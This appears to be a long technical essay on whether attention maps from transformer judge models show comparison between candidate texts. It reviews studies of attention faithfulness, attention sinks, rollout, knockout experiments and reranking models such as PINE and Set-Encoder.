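Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, Wiegreffe and Pinter, and Tutek and Šnajder all studied small networks, mostly recurrent ones. Their figures don't apply to a language model with a thousand heads, where shuffling one head's weights would be a much smaller change. Mixing is still a problem in transformers, because attention moves information between tokens. But attention is the only part of a transformer that does this, so blocking every route from one text to another isolates them, which makes transformers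 easier to test than recurrent networks.

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied how much attention patterns can vary among transformers that solve the same task. Their models had to continue strings of nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". An intuitive solution is to attend to the last unclosed bracket, and earlier researchers had found heads that seemed to do this.

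Wen and colleagues proved that many other attention patterns work too. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer encodes only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Such a model can predict perfectly at any length only if the contributions of an opening bracket and its partner cancel out in the second layer. Under some further conditions, this cancellation is also sufficient. Equal attention to every bracket meets the requirement. In "( [ ]", the vectors of the two square brackets can cancel, so the round bracket determines the answer. The attention map would be flat even though the model does what the task requires. Models forced to use equal attention were over 99% accurate.

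Ordinary training also produced very different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the model, one with information about position and one without, from 40 random starting points each. The average squared difference between the resulting attention matrices was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, not far below the 2.85 for random matrices. All the models were at least 97% accurate.

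Not every attention pattern will work, because the contributions still have to balance. Models that came closer to balance did better on strings about 16 times as long as those in training. When the first layer had a fixed, simple form, the average difference fell to 0.24. The experiments also used tiny models with one head per layer. Still, they show that two equally accurate judges could have very different maps, and that a judge with a flat map could be comparing the summaries.

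Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compared attention mathematically with two other kinds of explanation. One uses gradients. The other, LIME, removes random sets of words many times and fits a simple linear formula to the changes in the output. Their model has one attention layer with K heads, and its output is

f(x) = (1/K) Σᵢ Wᵢ Σₜ αᵢₜ vᵢₜ

where αᵢₜ is the attention that the summary token gives to token t in head i, vᵢₜ is the token's value vector, and Wᵢ holds the final weights for that head. A positive result means a positive review. The attention weight αᵢₜ is never negative, but the product Wᵢvᵢₜ can be, so a token with a large weight can push the output in either direction. A map of α alone can't show which.

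In one example, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, but none of the other methods did. LIME and one of the gradient methods also identified words that counted against a positive verdict. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and perturbations give more useful explanations than attention alone. However, their formulas cover only one layer, and information can reach the output in more ways in a model with many layers.

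Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether heavily weighted parts of an input raise or lower a model's confidence in its answer. They removed the part with the largest weight and checked whether confidence fell. If it rose, that part had counted against the answer. They applied the test to nine explanation methods on six tasks, using models that included two transformers that answer questions about images. Raw attention did worst. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which supplies a sign, helped considerably.

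This matters for judging because a judge may attend to a text's errors as well as its merits. If summary B contains a false date, the judge may attend strongly to the date, give B a lower score because of it, and still choose B for other reasons. The map would then highlight the date, even though it made that verdict less likely.

### A ranking model that reads one passage at a time

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *How Does BERT Rerank Passages?*, examined a 24-layer version of BERT that scores one passage at a time for a query. They added noise to the vectors after a chosen layer, rather than reading the attention weights, and adjusted the noise to remove as much information as possible while preserving the prediction. The vectors that had to stay intact were those that mattered for the score.

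To check this method, they deleted the words it ranked as most important and measured how far the predicted probability of relevance fell. The average fall was 0.565, compared with 0.265 for a gradient method, 0.135 for random words and only 0.043 for LIME. LIME works by changing the input, so methods of that kind are not automatically more faithful than others, and each one needs its own test.

The importance of the summary token fell over the first seven layers, fluctuated up to layer 16, and then rose until layer 24. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the token gathers evidence mainly after layer 16. By contrast, earlier studies of BERT's attention found that heads attend to the summary token in early layers and to the markers between texts in later ones.

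Jiang and colleagues say that the two results are compatible because they measure different things. Attention to the summary token shows how much other tokens draw on it, but the summary token must attend to other tokens to gather evidence. An analyst who measured only the attention the summary token received would miss the stage at which it becomes important for the score.

Part of the result follows from the model's design, because the score is computed from the summary token's vector after layer 24 and no other vector can affect the score at that point. The rise between layers 16 and 23 is more informative. The model also scores each text separately, so the study provides no evidence about comparison between candidates.

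### Tests on current language models

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most earlier evidence came from classifiers and relied on how sensitive the output was to changed weights. Its own procedure is stricter. It tests four models that write text from left to right, with between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters. For each, it first confirms that an intervention has moved 16% to 24% of the attention, and only then checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. The first step is needed because an unchanged answer means little if the attention hardly moved.

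Another approach is to delete parts of the input. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) removes sentences from the prompts of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, starting with those an explanation ranks highest. The faster the probability of the original output falls, the more faithful the explanation. One could test a judge's attention map in the same way by deleting the sentence of summary B that gets the most attention. As in Serrano and Smith's experiments, though, a sentence may seem unimportant only because another sentence repeats it.

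Some recent methods use attention to predict what such deletions would do. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats each head's attention weights as a separate input and learns how to combine them. Its predictions are about as good as those of earlier methods that need much more computation. This is evidence that attention contains information about influence. But the method has to learn how much to weight each head, so its success doesn't justify inferring influence from a plain average over all heads.

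*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) does something similar for models that reason about images. For each head, it averages the attention from a piece of the model's text to a region of the image. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads gives 1,152 such averages per region, and the method uses them to predict the effect of removing that region. It learns only from cases where the model's final answer was correct, so the same relationship between attention and effect may not hold when the model makes a mistake, which is often when people most want an explanation.

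*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed small language models through training as they learned to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words, and used attention to choose which heads to switch off. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, some heads in layer 3 began attending more to the word that settles the meaning just as the model got better at the task. Switching those heads off reduced performance more than switching off other heads in the same layer. Early in training, switching off two of them together did much more damage than switching off either one. By the end, switching off one of the two did nearly as much damage as switching off both, so they were no longer equally important, even though both had been chosen for their attention.

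The two original papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful account of a model's answer. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement between attention weights and other measures of a word's importance in models that don't mix words before attending to them. The recent studies use attention weights to predict influence or to find promising heads, then check the result with interventions.

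A large attention weight on summary B is therefore a reason to test whether changing B changes the judge's verdict. Even if it does, the judge may have scored each summary separately.

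## Which patterns in a map can be mistaken for comparison?

A judge's attention map can look like a comparison of two summaries when the pattern has a simpler cause, such as the length of a summary or the punctuation around it. An invented example helps to separate these causes. Suppose that summary A has 30 tokens and summary B has 60. One head at the score position gives 0.10 of its attention to the instruction, none to the article or the closing line, and the rest as follows:

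| | First token | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total attention | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Attention per token | 0.60 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Size of the value vectors | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Total attention × size | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

B leads in total attention and A in attention per token, as can happen whenever texts differ in length. But what a head passes on is attention multiplied by value vectors, and by that measure the summaries contribute equally. The first token gets five times as much attention as A and contributes a third as much. (The multiplication assumes that all the value vectors in a summary point the same way. In a real model they partly cancel out.)

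Direction matters as well as size. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define a token's contribution as

contribution = attention weight × (size of value vector / size of output) × cos θ

where the output is the sum of everything the attention heads pass on, and θ is the angle between the value vector and that output. The contributions add up to one, but a token whose value vector points against the output has a negative contribution, however much attention it gets.

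Setting the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero made four open models with seven or eight billion parameters worse at predicting text. The damage was greater when tokens were ranked by contribution than by attention, whatever share of them was removed. In Llama-3.1 8B, attention alone accounted for 5.5% of the variation in contributions. With the first token excluded, attention alone accounted for 44.9%, and attention multiplied by direction accounted for 83.4%. These percentages measure agreement with the contribution formula, which itself contains the attention weight, and not effects on a verdict.

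Even a contribution doesn't show which summary a head favours. It measures whether a value vector aligns with the output, and the output may favour either label. For example, if the head is reacting to a false date in summary B, a large contribution from B may count against B.

### Attention sinks

The first token's large share of attention in this example is realistic. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other common models the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token took 46.7% of all attention in one of their models, averaged over layers, and 83% in one layer.

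The usual explanation for attention sinks is that each row of attention weights must add up to one. A head whose output isn't needed must still put its attention somewhere, and attending to a token with a very small value vector barely changes the output. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves this for a simple task, in which the model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger appears and zero otherwise. Any one-layer model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on a fixed token whenever there is no trigger. When the researchers replaced the softmax with a function whose weights needn't add up to one, the sink disappeared and the model still solved the task.

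Su and colleagues describe two other explanations of sinks, both compatible with this one. In the first, unusually large weights in the MLPs produce extreme values at certain tokens, which make those tokens' keys match almost any query. In a mixture-of-experts model, removing three of the 6,144 experts made the sinks collapse. In the second, a sink acts as a constant because it adds nearly the same vector at every position. A GPT-2 model with a separate learned constant for this purpose formed no sinks.

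Two recent studies try to explain why the first position draws so much attention. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this attention sink to a small subnetwork that needs only the structure of causal attention and does not depend on the first word's meaning. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the averaging of value vectors, which leaves the first token with a different variance from the rest. By changing the attention mask, the researchers could produce a sink at any position they chose.

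Researchers disagree about whether sinks do anything. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that a sink's value vector is typically three to ten times smaller than others in the same head and points slightly against them. Cunningham and Cirone also found that the sink's value vector points against the others. When they shrank the sink's value vectors in Llama-3.1 8B towards zero, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They suggest that the sink cancels the combined effect of many weakly attended tokens.

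Some sinks have large value vectors, and *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these can dominate a head's output at many positions. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that the same vision models contain sinks with tiny value vectors, which let a head do nothing, and sinks with ordinary ones, which send the same information to every position. Both kinds appear on the map as a vertical stripe, so telling them apart requires checking the value vectors and outputs.

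In a judge with a causal mask, the first token's vector contains nothing about either summary, but the share of attention it receives can depend on them. Suppose this share falls from 0.60 to 0.20 in a later layer and all other shares grow in proportion. Summary A's share doubles from 0.12 to 0.24 and summary B's from 0.18 to 0.36. This could look as if the model has started comparing the summaries, although the ratio between their shares hasn't changed. Omitting the first token from the map and rescaling the rest has a similar effect, raising the original shares to 0.30 for A and 0.45 for B.

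### Separators and mixing

Commas, full stops and line breaks also attract attention, and unlike the first token, they can carry information from the text before them. The models in *SepLLM* (2024) can attend only to nearby tokens, the first few tokens and separators, so they must learn to store a summary of each segment in the separator that follows it. *SepLLM* argues that, because separators are so common in text, they play a similar role in models without this restriction. It is less certain how much an ordinary judge stores in its separators.

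Suppose the line break after summary A holds a condensed version of A. Tokens in B that attend to the line break then take in content from A, but the cell from B to A stays empty if the analyst has put line breaks in their own block. If the analyst counts the line break as part of A, the cell turns dark, but it would be just as dark if the line break were an attention sink that held no content from A.

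Separators also change the attention between the texts on either side. *SepSeq* (2026), which adds them to long sequences of numbers, finds that they draw attention to themselves and reduce attention between segments. Adding a separator to a judge's prompt could therefore be enough to make a cross-candidate cell paler.

The model's representations of the words in summary B can also contain information from summary A, so attention that appears to go only to B may also bring information from A to the score position.

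Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, studied how much information attended tokens already contained from other tokens. Their prompts included worked examples of reasoning problems. One example mentioned jars that hold 160 quarters, and Llama-3-8B wrongly used this number in its answer to a different question. The token "160" contained little information from the words around it. In two cases that the model answered correctly, the influential token already contained a good deal of information from its context.

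Two tokens with the same weight on an attention map can carry very different content, since one may hold little more than its own word and the other much of a passage. One study looked for tokens of the first kind by measuring how much attention each token gives to itself, because a token that keeps most of its attention can't gather much from others. Blocking attention from the answer to these tokens raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the algebra benchmark AQuA from 40.9% to 46.9%, or by 15 of 254 questions, but on the larger benchmark GSM8K only from 70.3% to 71.2%.

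Language models routinely use earlier words to interpret later ones, so attention from one candidate text to another doesn't by itself show that the model is comparing them. For example, if summary A names the mayor and summary B says only "the mayor", B's tokens may attend to A to identify the person, and this needn't affect how the model rates B.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout is an attempt to account for mixing by following attention through all the layers. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) compares three versions, including a well-known one that Abnar and Zuidema published in 2020. It averages each layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and multiplies the results:

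R = Âₗ · … · Â₂ · Â₁, where Â = ½A + ½I and l is the number of layers

The identity matrix represents the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward. The residual stream and attention each get a weight of ½ in every layer. Suppose that in a two-layer model, B gives A 0.4 of its attention in layer 1 and the score position gives B 0.3 of its attention in layer 2. The route from A through B to the score position then counts for ½ × 0.4 × ½ × 0.3 = 0.03. The equal weights are an assumption, so *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* also tries a version that measures the residual stream's share in each layer.

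Rollout still leaves out the value vectors, the MLPs and the normalisation between layers. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) reports that, for the vision model DINOv2-L, rollout over 24 layers wrongly predicts that all parts of an image end up with almost the same vector. The vectors differ enough to be used for tasks such as estimating the depth of each pixel.

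Sinks are also a problem in rollout maps. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) presents such maps for six language models, including Llama 3.2 3B. For all six models, attention is concentrated on a few unimportant tokens, and the maps for different sentences are hard to tell apart.

Attention weights are also never negative, so one route in a rollout can't cancel another. If B's tokens attend to A at all and a later layer attends to B, the rollout will contain a positive route from A through B to the verdict, whether that route carries an evaluation, a name or nothing useful.

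### Averages, long lists and re-weighting

Averaging over heads can make it look as if a single head draws on both summaries. If one head gives all its attention to summary A and another gives all of it to summary B, the average is 0.5 for each summary. The average is the same if both heads divide their attention equally between A and B, but only then does a single head combine information from both.

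*HeadRank*, which trains eight selected heads to rank documents, shows how much the choice of heads can matter. Using all heads instead of eight lowered the smallest model's score on FiQA, a dataset of financial questions, from 25.99 to 8.97. *HeadRank* attributes the drop to noise from the other heads. But the same model scored 22.70 with all its heads before any training, so noise in ordinary attention can't explain most of the drop. Training all the heads may have made their attention worse.

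The study is mainly about how attention scores become alike in long lists. With 40 documents in the prompt, existing methods gave nearly the same score to many of those the search engine had ranked 11th to 30th. The attention heads may be failing to distinguish these documents, but on a map the even band of scores could be mistaken for a sign that the model is comparing many candidates. Some similarity is natural because the search engine had found these documents about equally relevant, but they did differ in relevance. After training, the largest model moved 57.4% of the relevant documents in this range into the top quarter of the list, and only 14.2% of the irrelevant ones.

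In *ReAttn*, Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026) try to correct two other distortions without any training. Attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens in a few documents, and words that also appear in the query receive more of it. *HeadRank* has an example of the second distortion. The query is a claim to check, that Jeb Bush's mother is Laura Bush, and the attention of all heads together ranks an article about Miss Beazley, Laura Bush's dog, first. Two summaries of one news article share many names and phrases, so the cell from B to A may show high attention for the same reason.

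To reduce this effect, Tian and colleagues multiply the attention to each query word in a document by

w = log((N + 1) / (n + 1)) / log(N + 1)

where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. With 200 documents, a word that appears in all of them gets a weight of 0, a word in 20 of them gets 0.43, and a word in only one gets 0.87. A second adjustment lowers the scores of documents in which a few tokens get most of the attention, and raises the scores of documents in which it is more spread out.

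These corrections are used in addition to subtracting an "N/A" query, and they improved average scores by about a point or less. With selected heads in Llama-3.1 8B, for example, the average rose from 50.0 to 50.9. The corrections adjust only the attention weights, so they can't make up for differences in the size or direction of the value vectors.

The re-weighting can also be mistaken for comparison. Because n depends on the whole list, replacing one document can change the scores of the others and even reverse their order, although the model's attention to them hasn't changed. The scores then depend on one another because of the formula, and the model may have scored each document separately.

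### Hand-picked examples

With so many maps to choose from, an analyst can easily find one that looks like a comparison. Suppose that each head attends from the court ruling in summary B to the matching passage in A by chance on one in every 1,000 prompts. In a model with 1,024 independent heads, at least one head would then have a 64% chance of doing so on a given prompt. Ten prompts would yield about ten such maps.

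Yan, Shen and colleagues write that they chose a layer with "pronounced phenomena" for each of their examples. This makes the pattern easier to see, but a reader can't tell from the pictures how common it is. Cunningham and Cirone instead illustrated their method with randomly selected heads and layers.

A single example can also fit more than one explanation. In *HeadRank*'s Jeb Bush example, the trained heads rank the right article first and attend strongly to "second", "son" and "of". *HeadRank* concludes that the heads follow grammatical relations rather than surface wording. But these words don't name Bush's mother, who is the subject of the claim. The heads might just attend to any words about family when the query mentions a mother.

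### One map, two kinds of judge

Even if an analyst avoids all these errors and shows, over thousands of prompts, that certain heads attend from B to A and that the score position attends to both, the judge could still be using either separable scoring or relational comparison. Attention weights are computed from queries and keys, so they don't show what the heads carry, which depends on the values.

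Two judges with identical queries and keys could still choose different summaries. Judged against the article alone, summary A deserves a 6 and summary B a 5. In the first judge, attention from B to A carries only the topic, which doesn't affect the rating, so the judge picks A. In the second, the same attention carries the information that A leaves out the court ruling. B mentions the ruling, so its rating rises to 7 and the judge picks B.

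This extra information could change the attention maps in later layers, but it doesn't have to. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and the information could occupy some that affect the final rating but not later queries and keys. Every head in every layer would then have the same attention matrix in both judges, even though they reach opposite verdicts. Conversely, the experiments with shuffled weights showed that different maps can go with the same output.

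One could tell the judges apart by replacing A with a summary that mentions the ruling. The second judge's rating of B would fall back to 5, and the first judge's would stay the same.

### Models without a complete map

In many current models, most layers have no attention matrix to plot. Qwen's specifications for its open model Qwen3.5-9B list 32 layers in groups of four. In each group, three layers use Gated DeltaNet and only the fourth uses full attention. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention, which updates a fixed-size memory as it reads instead of computing a separate weight for every pair of tokens. According to the online article *Qwen3.5*, the related model Qwen3-Next has the same three-to-one ratio, and the major Chinese labs each have their own approach to attention.

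A conventional attention map of Qwen3.5-9B can cover only the 8 of its 32 layers that use full attention. In the other 24, content from summary A can enter the running memory and reach summary B or the score position without appearing on the map. B's tokens could therefore contain information from A even if the cell from B to A were empty in all eight mapped layers.

These eight layers also have gates, which Qiu and colleagues, who work on the Qwen models, tested in detail. In their preferred design, the model computes numbers between 0 and 1 from the reading token's vector and multiplies each head's output by them. An attention map doesn't include this step because it happens after the softmax, so the map can show a head attending strongly to both summaries even when the gate removes nearly all of that head's output.

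Gating also changes the map itself. A head that can close its gate no longer needs a sink, and in Qiu and colleagues' experiments the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Each row still adds up to one, so the other tokens receive more attention. With a gate, the cells for summaries A and B may therefore be much darker even if the model uses the summaries no more than it would without one.

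Outsiders can't draw attention maps for proprietary judges such as GPT-4-Turbo. Wen and colleagues found that equally accurate models can have very different attention patterns, so a map from an open model would be a poor substitute.

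## What happens to the scores when attention between candidates is blocked?

Two judge models can have the same attention map even if only one of them uses the information that attention moves from summary A to summary B. A researcher can tell them apart by blocking attention between the summaries and checking whether the verdict changes. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) calls this method attention knockout. Only attention moves information between tokens, so blocking it between two texts should change any verdict that depends on information passing from one to the other.

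The researcher chooses which tokens to block from attending to which others, for example B's tokens to A's, and the range of layers and heads to block them in. The program sets the attention scores for those pairs to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later tokens, so their attention weights become zero. The researcher runs the model on the same prompt with this block in place and compares the new output with the original.

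Knocking out one attention link also changes the weights on the others. Suppose a head at the score position gives 0.60 of its attention to the first token, 0.10 to the instruction, 0.12 to summary A and 0.18 to summary B. Because the weights must still add up to one, blocking attention to A raises the other three to about 0.68, 0.11 and 0.20. The score may then change because A is missing or because the other weights have increased.

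Control knockouts help separate these effects. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) tests whether certain heads link an item to its associated cultural identity. As a control, it blocks the same kind of link between the item and an unrelated identity, which should make no difference. It also repeats the experiment 100 times to measure how much the result varies by chance.

Blocking attention in a single layer is rarely enough, because B's tokens can receive the same content from A one layer later. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, the study of the tree-climbing model, blocked links in the last two layers at the same time for this reason.

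The result also depends on how one measures the change. *Map the Flow* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about videos, uses

change in percent = 100 × (p_knockout − p_base) / p_base

where p is the probability of the model's original answer. For a judge with two labels, the difference between their logits is more sensitive. If label B leads by 4.6, its probability is 0.99. A knockout that halves this lead lowers the probability only to 0.91, a change of −8%.

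### Blocking attention between answer options

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, applied knockouts to Laya, a model with 421 million parameters and no causal mask. Laya answers a question about a text by scoring several candidate options at once. Each option is a marker token followed by a name, such as "billing", and a description. The program reads the option's score at its marker.

Khan and colleagues tested whether Laya follows the names or the descriptions by moving each name to another option's description and counting how often the model chose the option with the right name and the wrong description. A version they had fine-tuned did so on 66.9% of 320 questions. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 lowered this to 16.2%. Accuracy with the names in their original places hardly changed (90.3% before, 90.0% after). Blocking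 the descriptions in the same layers raised the rate of following the name to 86.2%. General damage can't explain the drop to 16.2%, because it wouldn't make a model better at following descriptions.

Another of their knockouts stopped each marker from attending to the other options. It changed the rate by at most 5.9 points in any group of four layers, and in layers 14 to 17 accuracy with the original names stayed at 90.3%. The markers therefore seem to depend little on direct attention to the competing options. This is unsurprising because these questions mostly ask which department, topic or fault a text is about, and whether a message concerns billing, for example, rarely depends on the other options.

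The same experiment shows why we can learn little about indirect routes from such a result. Blocking the markers from attending to the text in all 28 layers also left accuracy at 90.3%, even though the task is to classify that text. The text's content must have reached the markers another way, probably through the words of the options, which had attended to the text. Content from competing options could reach the markers the same way.

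Khan and colleagues tested attention between options by blocking it in every layer, so that the names and descriptions of each option could not attend to other options. Accuracy with the original names fell to 86.6%. On the department and topic questions, the rate of following misplaced names rose from 58.8% to 74.4%. Attention between options therefore clearly made a difference, although it may only help the model to interpret short names. Khan and colleagues call the results of such control knockouts flat, but that describes the knockouts that covered four layers at a time.

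In the same study, an attention map would have roughly identified the layers that mattered but pointed to the wrong heads. Blocking markers' attention to their names tended to have a larger effect in groups of layers where that attention was strong (a correlation of 0.73, from 13 overlapping groups). For individual heads, the correlation between attention to the name and the effect of disabling the head was 0.01, and one of the two most important heads gave the name practically no attention.

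Khan and colleagues wrote down twelve predictions before running the experiments, and nine were wrong. For example, they expected the model to read the names in the first eight layers, but blocking attention there changed the rate by at most 0.6 points. Without a written prediction, they could easily have made up an explanation for layers 14 to 17 afterwards.

### Backup routes and damage

A knockout may have no effect because the model has another way to get the information. Researchers call a head that takes over when another one fails a backup head, and different tokens can also back one another up. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text. The researchers showed it a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside the star. At the colon where the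 answer begins, 32 heads normally read the letter from the image. With their attention to the image blocked, the model still gave the right letter in 88.2% of cases, because tokens earlier in the prompt had also read it. Blocking that route too reduced the figure to 2.6%.

In Laya, the backup was spread over many heads. Disabling the ten heads with the largest effect lowered the rate of following misplaced names from 75.0% to 66.9% on questions not used to choose the heads. Blocking the links from markers to names in four layers lowered it to 19.4%. Disabling 80 heads had a larger effect than disabling ten but also cut accuracy with the original names to 41.9%, because those heads have other functions.

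A stronger route can also hide a weaker one. Khan and colleagues trained another version of Laya on examples with changed names, which taught it to follow the descriptions. This version followed misplaced names only 11.2% of the time, and blocking attention to the names lowered the rate to 4.7%, so the names hardly seemed to matter. But blocking attention to the descriptions raised the rate to 55.9%. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model still reads the names but normally follows the descriptions. Part of the rise may come from the blocking itself, because attention that can no longer go to the descriptions goes elsewhere, including to the names.

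The opposite error is to conclude that the model compares the summaries because blocking attention changes its verdict. The model wasn't trained with attention from summary B to summary A blocked, so blocking it may produce vectors that later layers can't process properly. This could change the verdict even if the model never compared the summaries.

### Changing the attention of an untrained judge

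This problem affects the most direct evidence from judging. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had language models choose the better of two answers on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known winner. In one condition, they blocked the second answer from attending to the first, without retraining the model. The table shows Llama-3-8B's percentage accuracy on the reasoning questions. The last row is their own method, PINE.

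| Attention between the answers | Better answer first | Better answer second | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.3 | 66.0 | 65.3 |
| Blocked | 43.7 | 66.7 | 55.9 |
| In both directions (PINE) | 73.4 | 73.4 | 73.4 |

Blocking attention between the candidates lowered accuracy, averaged over the two fixed orders, from 73.2% to 55.2%, not far above guessing. The judge also switched from favouring the first answer to favouring the second. With Qwen1.5-7B, the same average fell from 58.2% to 52.4%, and the existing preference for the first answer became stronger.

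So these judges depend on attention from one answer to the other. They may use it to check the second answer against the first, in which case blocking it removes a real comparison. But the large change in position bias suggests that the block may also have disturbed the models more generally. A control that blocked an equal number of links from the second answer to the question would help decide between these explanations.

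PINE instead lets each answer attend to the other. Wang and colleagues trace position bias to the causal mask and the position encoding, and PINE changes both. When the tokens of one answer attend to the rest of the prompt, PINE treats that answer as the last one. It ranks any other candidates by how much attention they would receive without position encoding, corrected for length, and places the highest-ranked one closest. None of these steps depends on the original order, so the output can't depend on it either.

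Wang and colleagues report that PINE gains 8.1 points over ordinary attention, but they measure this from the random-order score of 65.3%. A random mix of the two orders should score close to their average of 73.2%, and it is unclear why this one scored so much lower. Measured from the average of the two orders, PINE gains almost nothing with Llama-3-8B and about 3.5 points with the 70-billion-parameter version. PINE is useful because it removes the effect of order with little or no loss of accuracy, but these gains are only weak evidence that judges compare answers better when each answer can attend to the other.

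### Retraining under a different mask

If blocking attention between candidates changes a trained model's output, and blocking other attention links as a control doesn't, then that model uses attention between candidates. Retraining with this attention blocked instead tests whether a model can learn the task without it. BlockRank, for example, learned to rank passages almost as well without attention between them, but this doesn't show how the unrestricted model ranks them. If a retrained model does worse, the task may require attention between candidates, or the training may have failed to find another solution.

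*Set-Encoder* (Schlatt, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) runs the comparison in reverse by adding attention between passages to a pointwise ranking model, which has none. The Set-Encoder adds one interaction token to each passage's sequence. The tokens of every other passage can attend to this token, so it can pass on a condensed version of its passage. Positions start from zero in every sequence, so the order of the passages can't affect the ranking.

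On ordinary web searches, attention between candidates made little difference. The larger Set-Encoder, with 330 million parameters, averaged 76.0 nDCG@10 over four tests, and the pointwise model of the same size averaged 75.6. Schlatt and colleagues point out that the people who labelled these passages judged each one on its own, so a ranking model didn't need to consider the others.

Schlatt and colleagues then trained the models on a task in which the other passages do matter. The models had to rank relevant passages highly but put only one of several near-duplicates near the top. They were scored with a version of nDCG that gives almost no credit for a second passage from the same group of near-duplicates. The two columns are sets of searches from 2019 and 2020.

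| Model and training | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, relevance only | 71.8 | 74.5 |
| Pointwise, novelty | 78.5 | 75.3 |
| Set-Encoder, novelty | 77.9 | 74.3 |
| Set-Encoder, duplicate detection first, then novelty | 82.1 | 80.3 |
| The same training, with the ordinary summary token in place of the interaction token | 77.3 | 74.8 |

The Set-Encoder beat the pointwise model only after it had learned to recognise exact copies of a passage in the list. Until then, it had access to the other passages but gained nothing from them, like the scorers that failed the median test after ordinary training. Longer training alone is a less likely explanation for the lead, because the version in the bottom row was also trained to detect duplicates but never learned to, and it did no better than the pointwise model.

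The pointwise model also improved when trained for novelty, although it never processes two passages together. A better score on a novelty task is therefore not enough to show that a model compares passages. The Set-Encoder's lead over the pointwise model (3.6 and 5.0 points) was not statistically significant in either set. The evidence that attention between passages helped comes more from the pattern across the rows than from any one figure.

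Jina AI's *jina-reranker-v3.5* (2026) describes a successor to jina-reranker-v3 that restricts attention between documents without removing it. In 17 of the new model's 28 layers, each token can attend only to a window of 1,024 tokens. The other 11 layers, including the last, have no such limit. The new model, released in July 2026, scored 63.20 on BEIR, compared with 62.10 for jina-reranker-v3. On searches of structured records, it scored 48.3, compared with 38.7 for the older model.

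The training changed as well, so these gains don't show that attention between distant documents is useless or harmful. Jina AI added legal, medical, financial and multilingual examples, and gave the greatest weight to structured data, where the score rose most. The restricted model was also trained to imitate a version with full attention, which is a fairer comparison because that version had been trained on the same new data. Before the imitation stage, the restricted model was consistently behind on several benchmarks. Afterwards, it reached over 97% of the full-attention version's ranking quality. The restriction therefore lowered ranking quality, but further training recovered most of the loss.

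The window doesn't isolate the documents either. In one of Jina AI's speed tests, the documents averaged 146 tokens, so a window could cover about seven of them, and the 11 unrestricted layers could still connect the whole list. The company found that limiting the last layer as well made rankings much worse. The query vector at the end has to draw on all the documents, which could explain this result, so it doesn't show that the documents need to attend to one another.

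Jina AI also measured how much a document's score can change while the document and query stay the same. The largest change was 0.185 from moving the document within the list, 0.057 from changing the number of documents, and 0.034 from making the other documents easier or harder to tell apart from a good match. The other documents affect the score, but in these tests their content mattered far less than the position of the document being scored.

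### From an attention map to a controlled experiment

Two studies of models that read images show how to follow up an attention map with an experiment. In *Gaze Heads* (2026), Gandikota and Bau asked Qwen3-VL-8B about each panel of six-panel comic strips in turn and measured how much attention each head gave to that panel. They kept the 100 heads, out of 1,152, with the highest average attention.

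The evidence so far was only a pattern in the maps. The researchers then changed the attention scores in these heads so that they attended to one chosen panel and not to the other five. On 500 new strips, another language model judged which panel each answer described. The answer described the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 14.6% when the researchers redirected heads outside the group. Guessing would give 16.7%. Redirecting all the heads produced nonsense, and the success rate fell to 0.9%.

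If the experiment had changed all heads at once, the damage would have hidden the effect. The result shows that these heads can control what the model describes, but not that they normally do, because the experiment forces them into a pattern they may not produce on their own.

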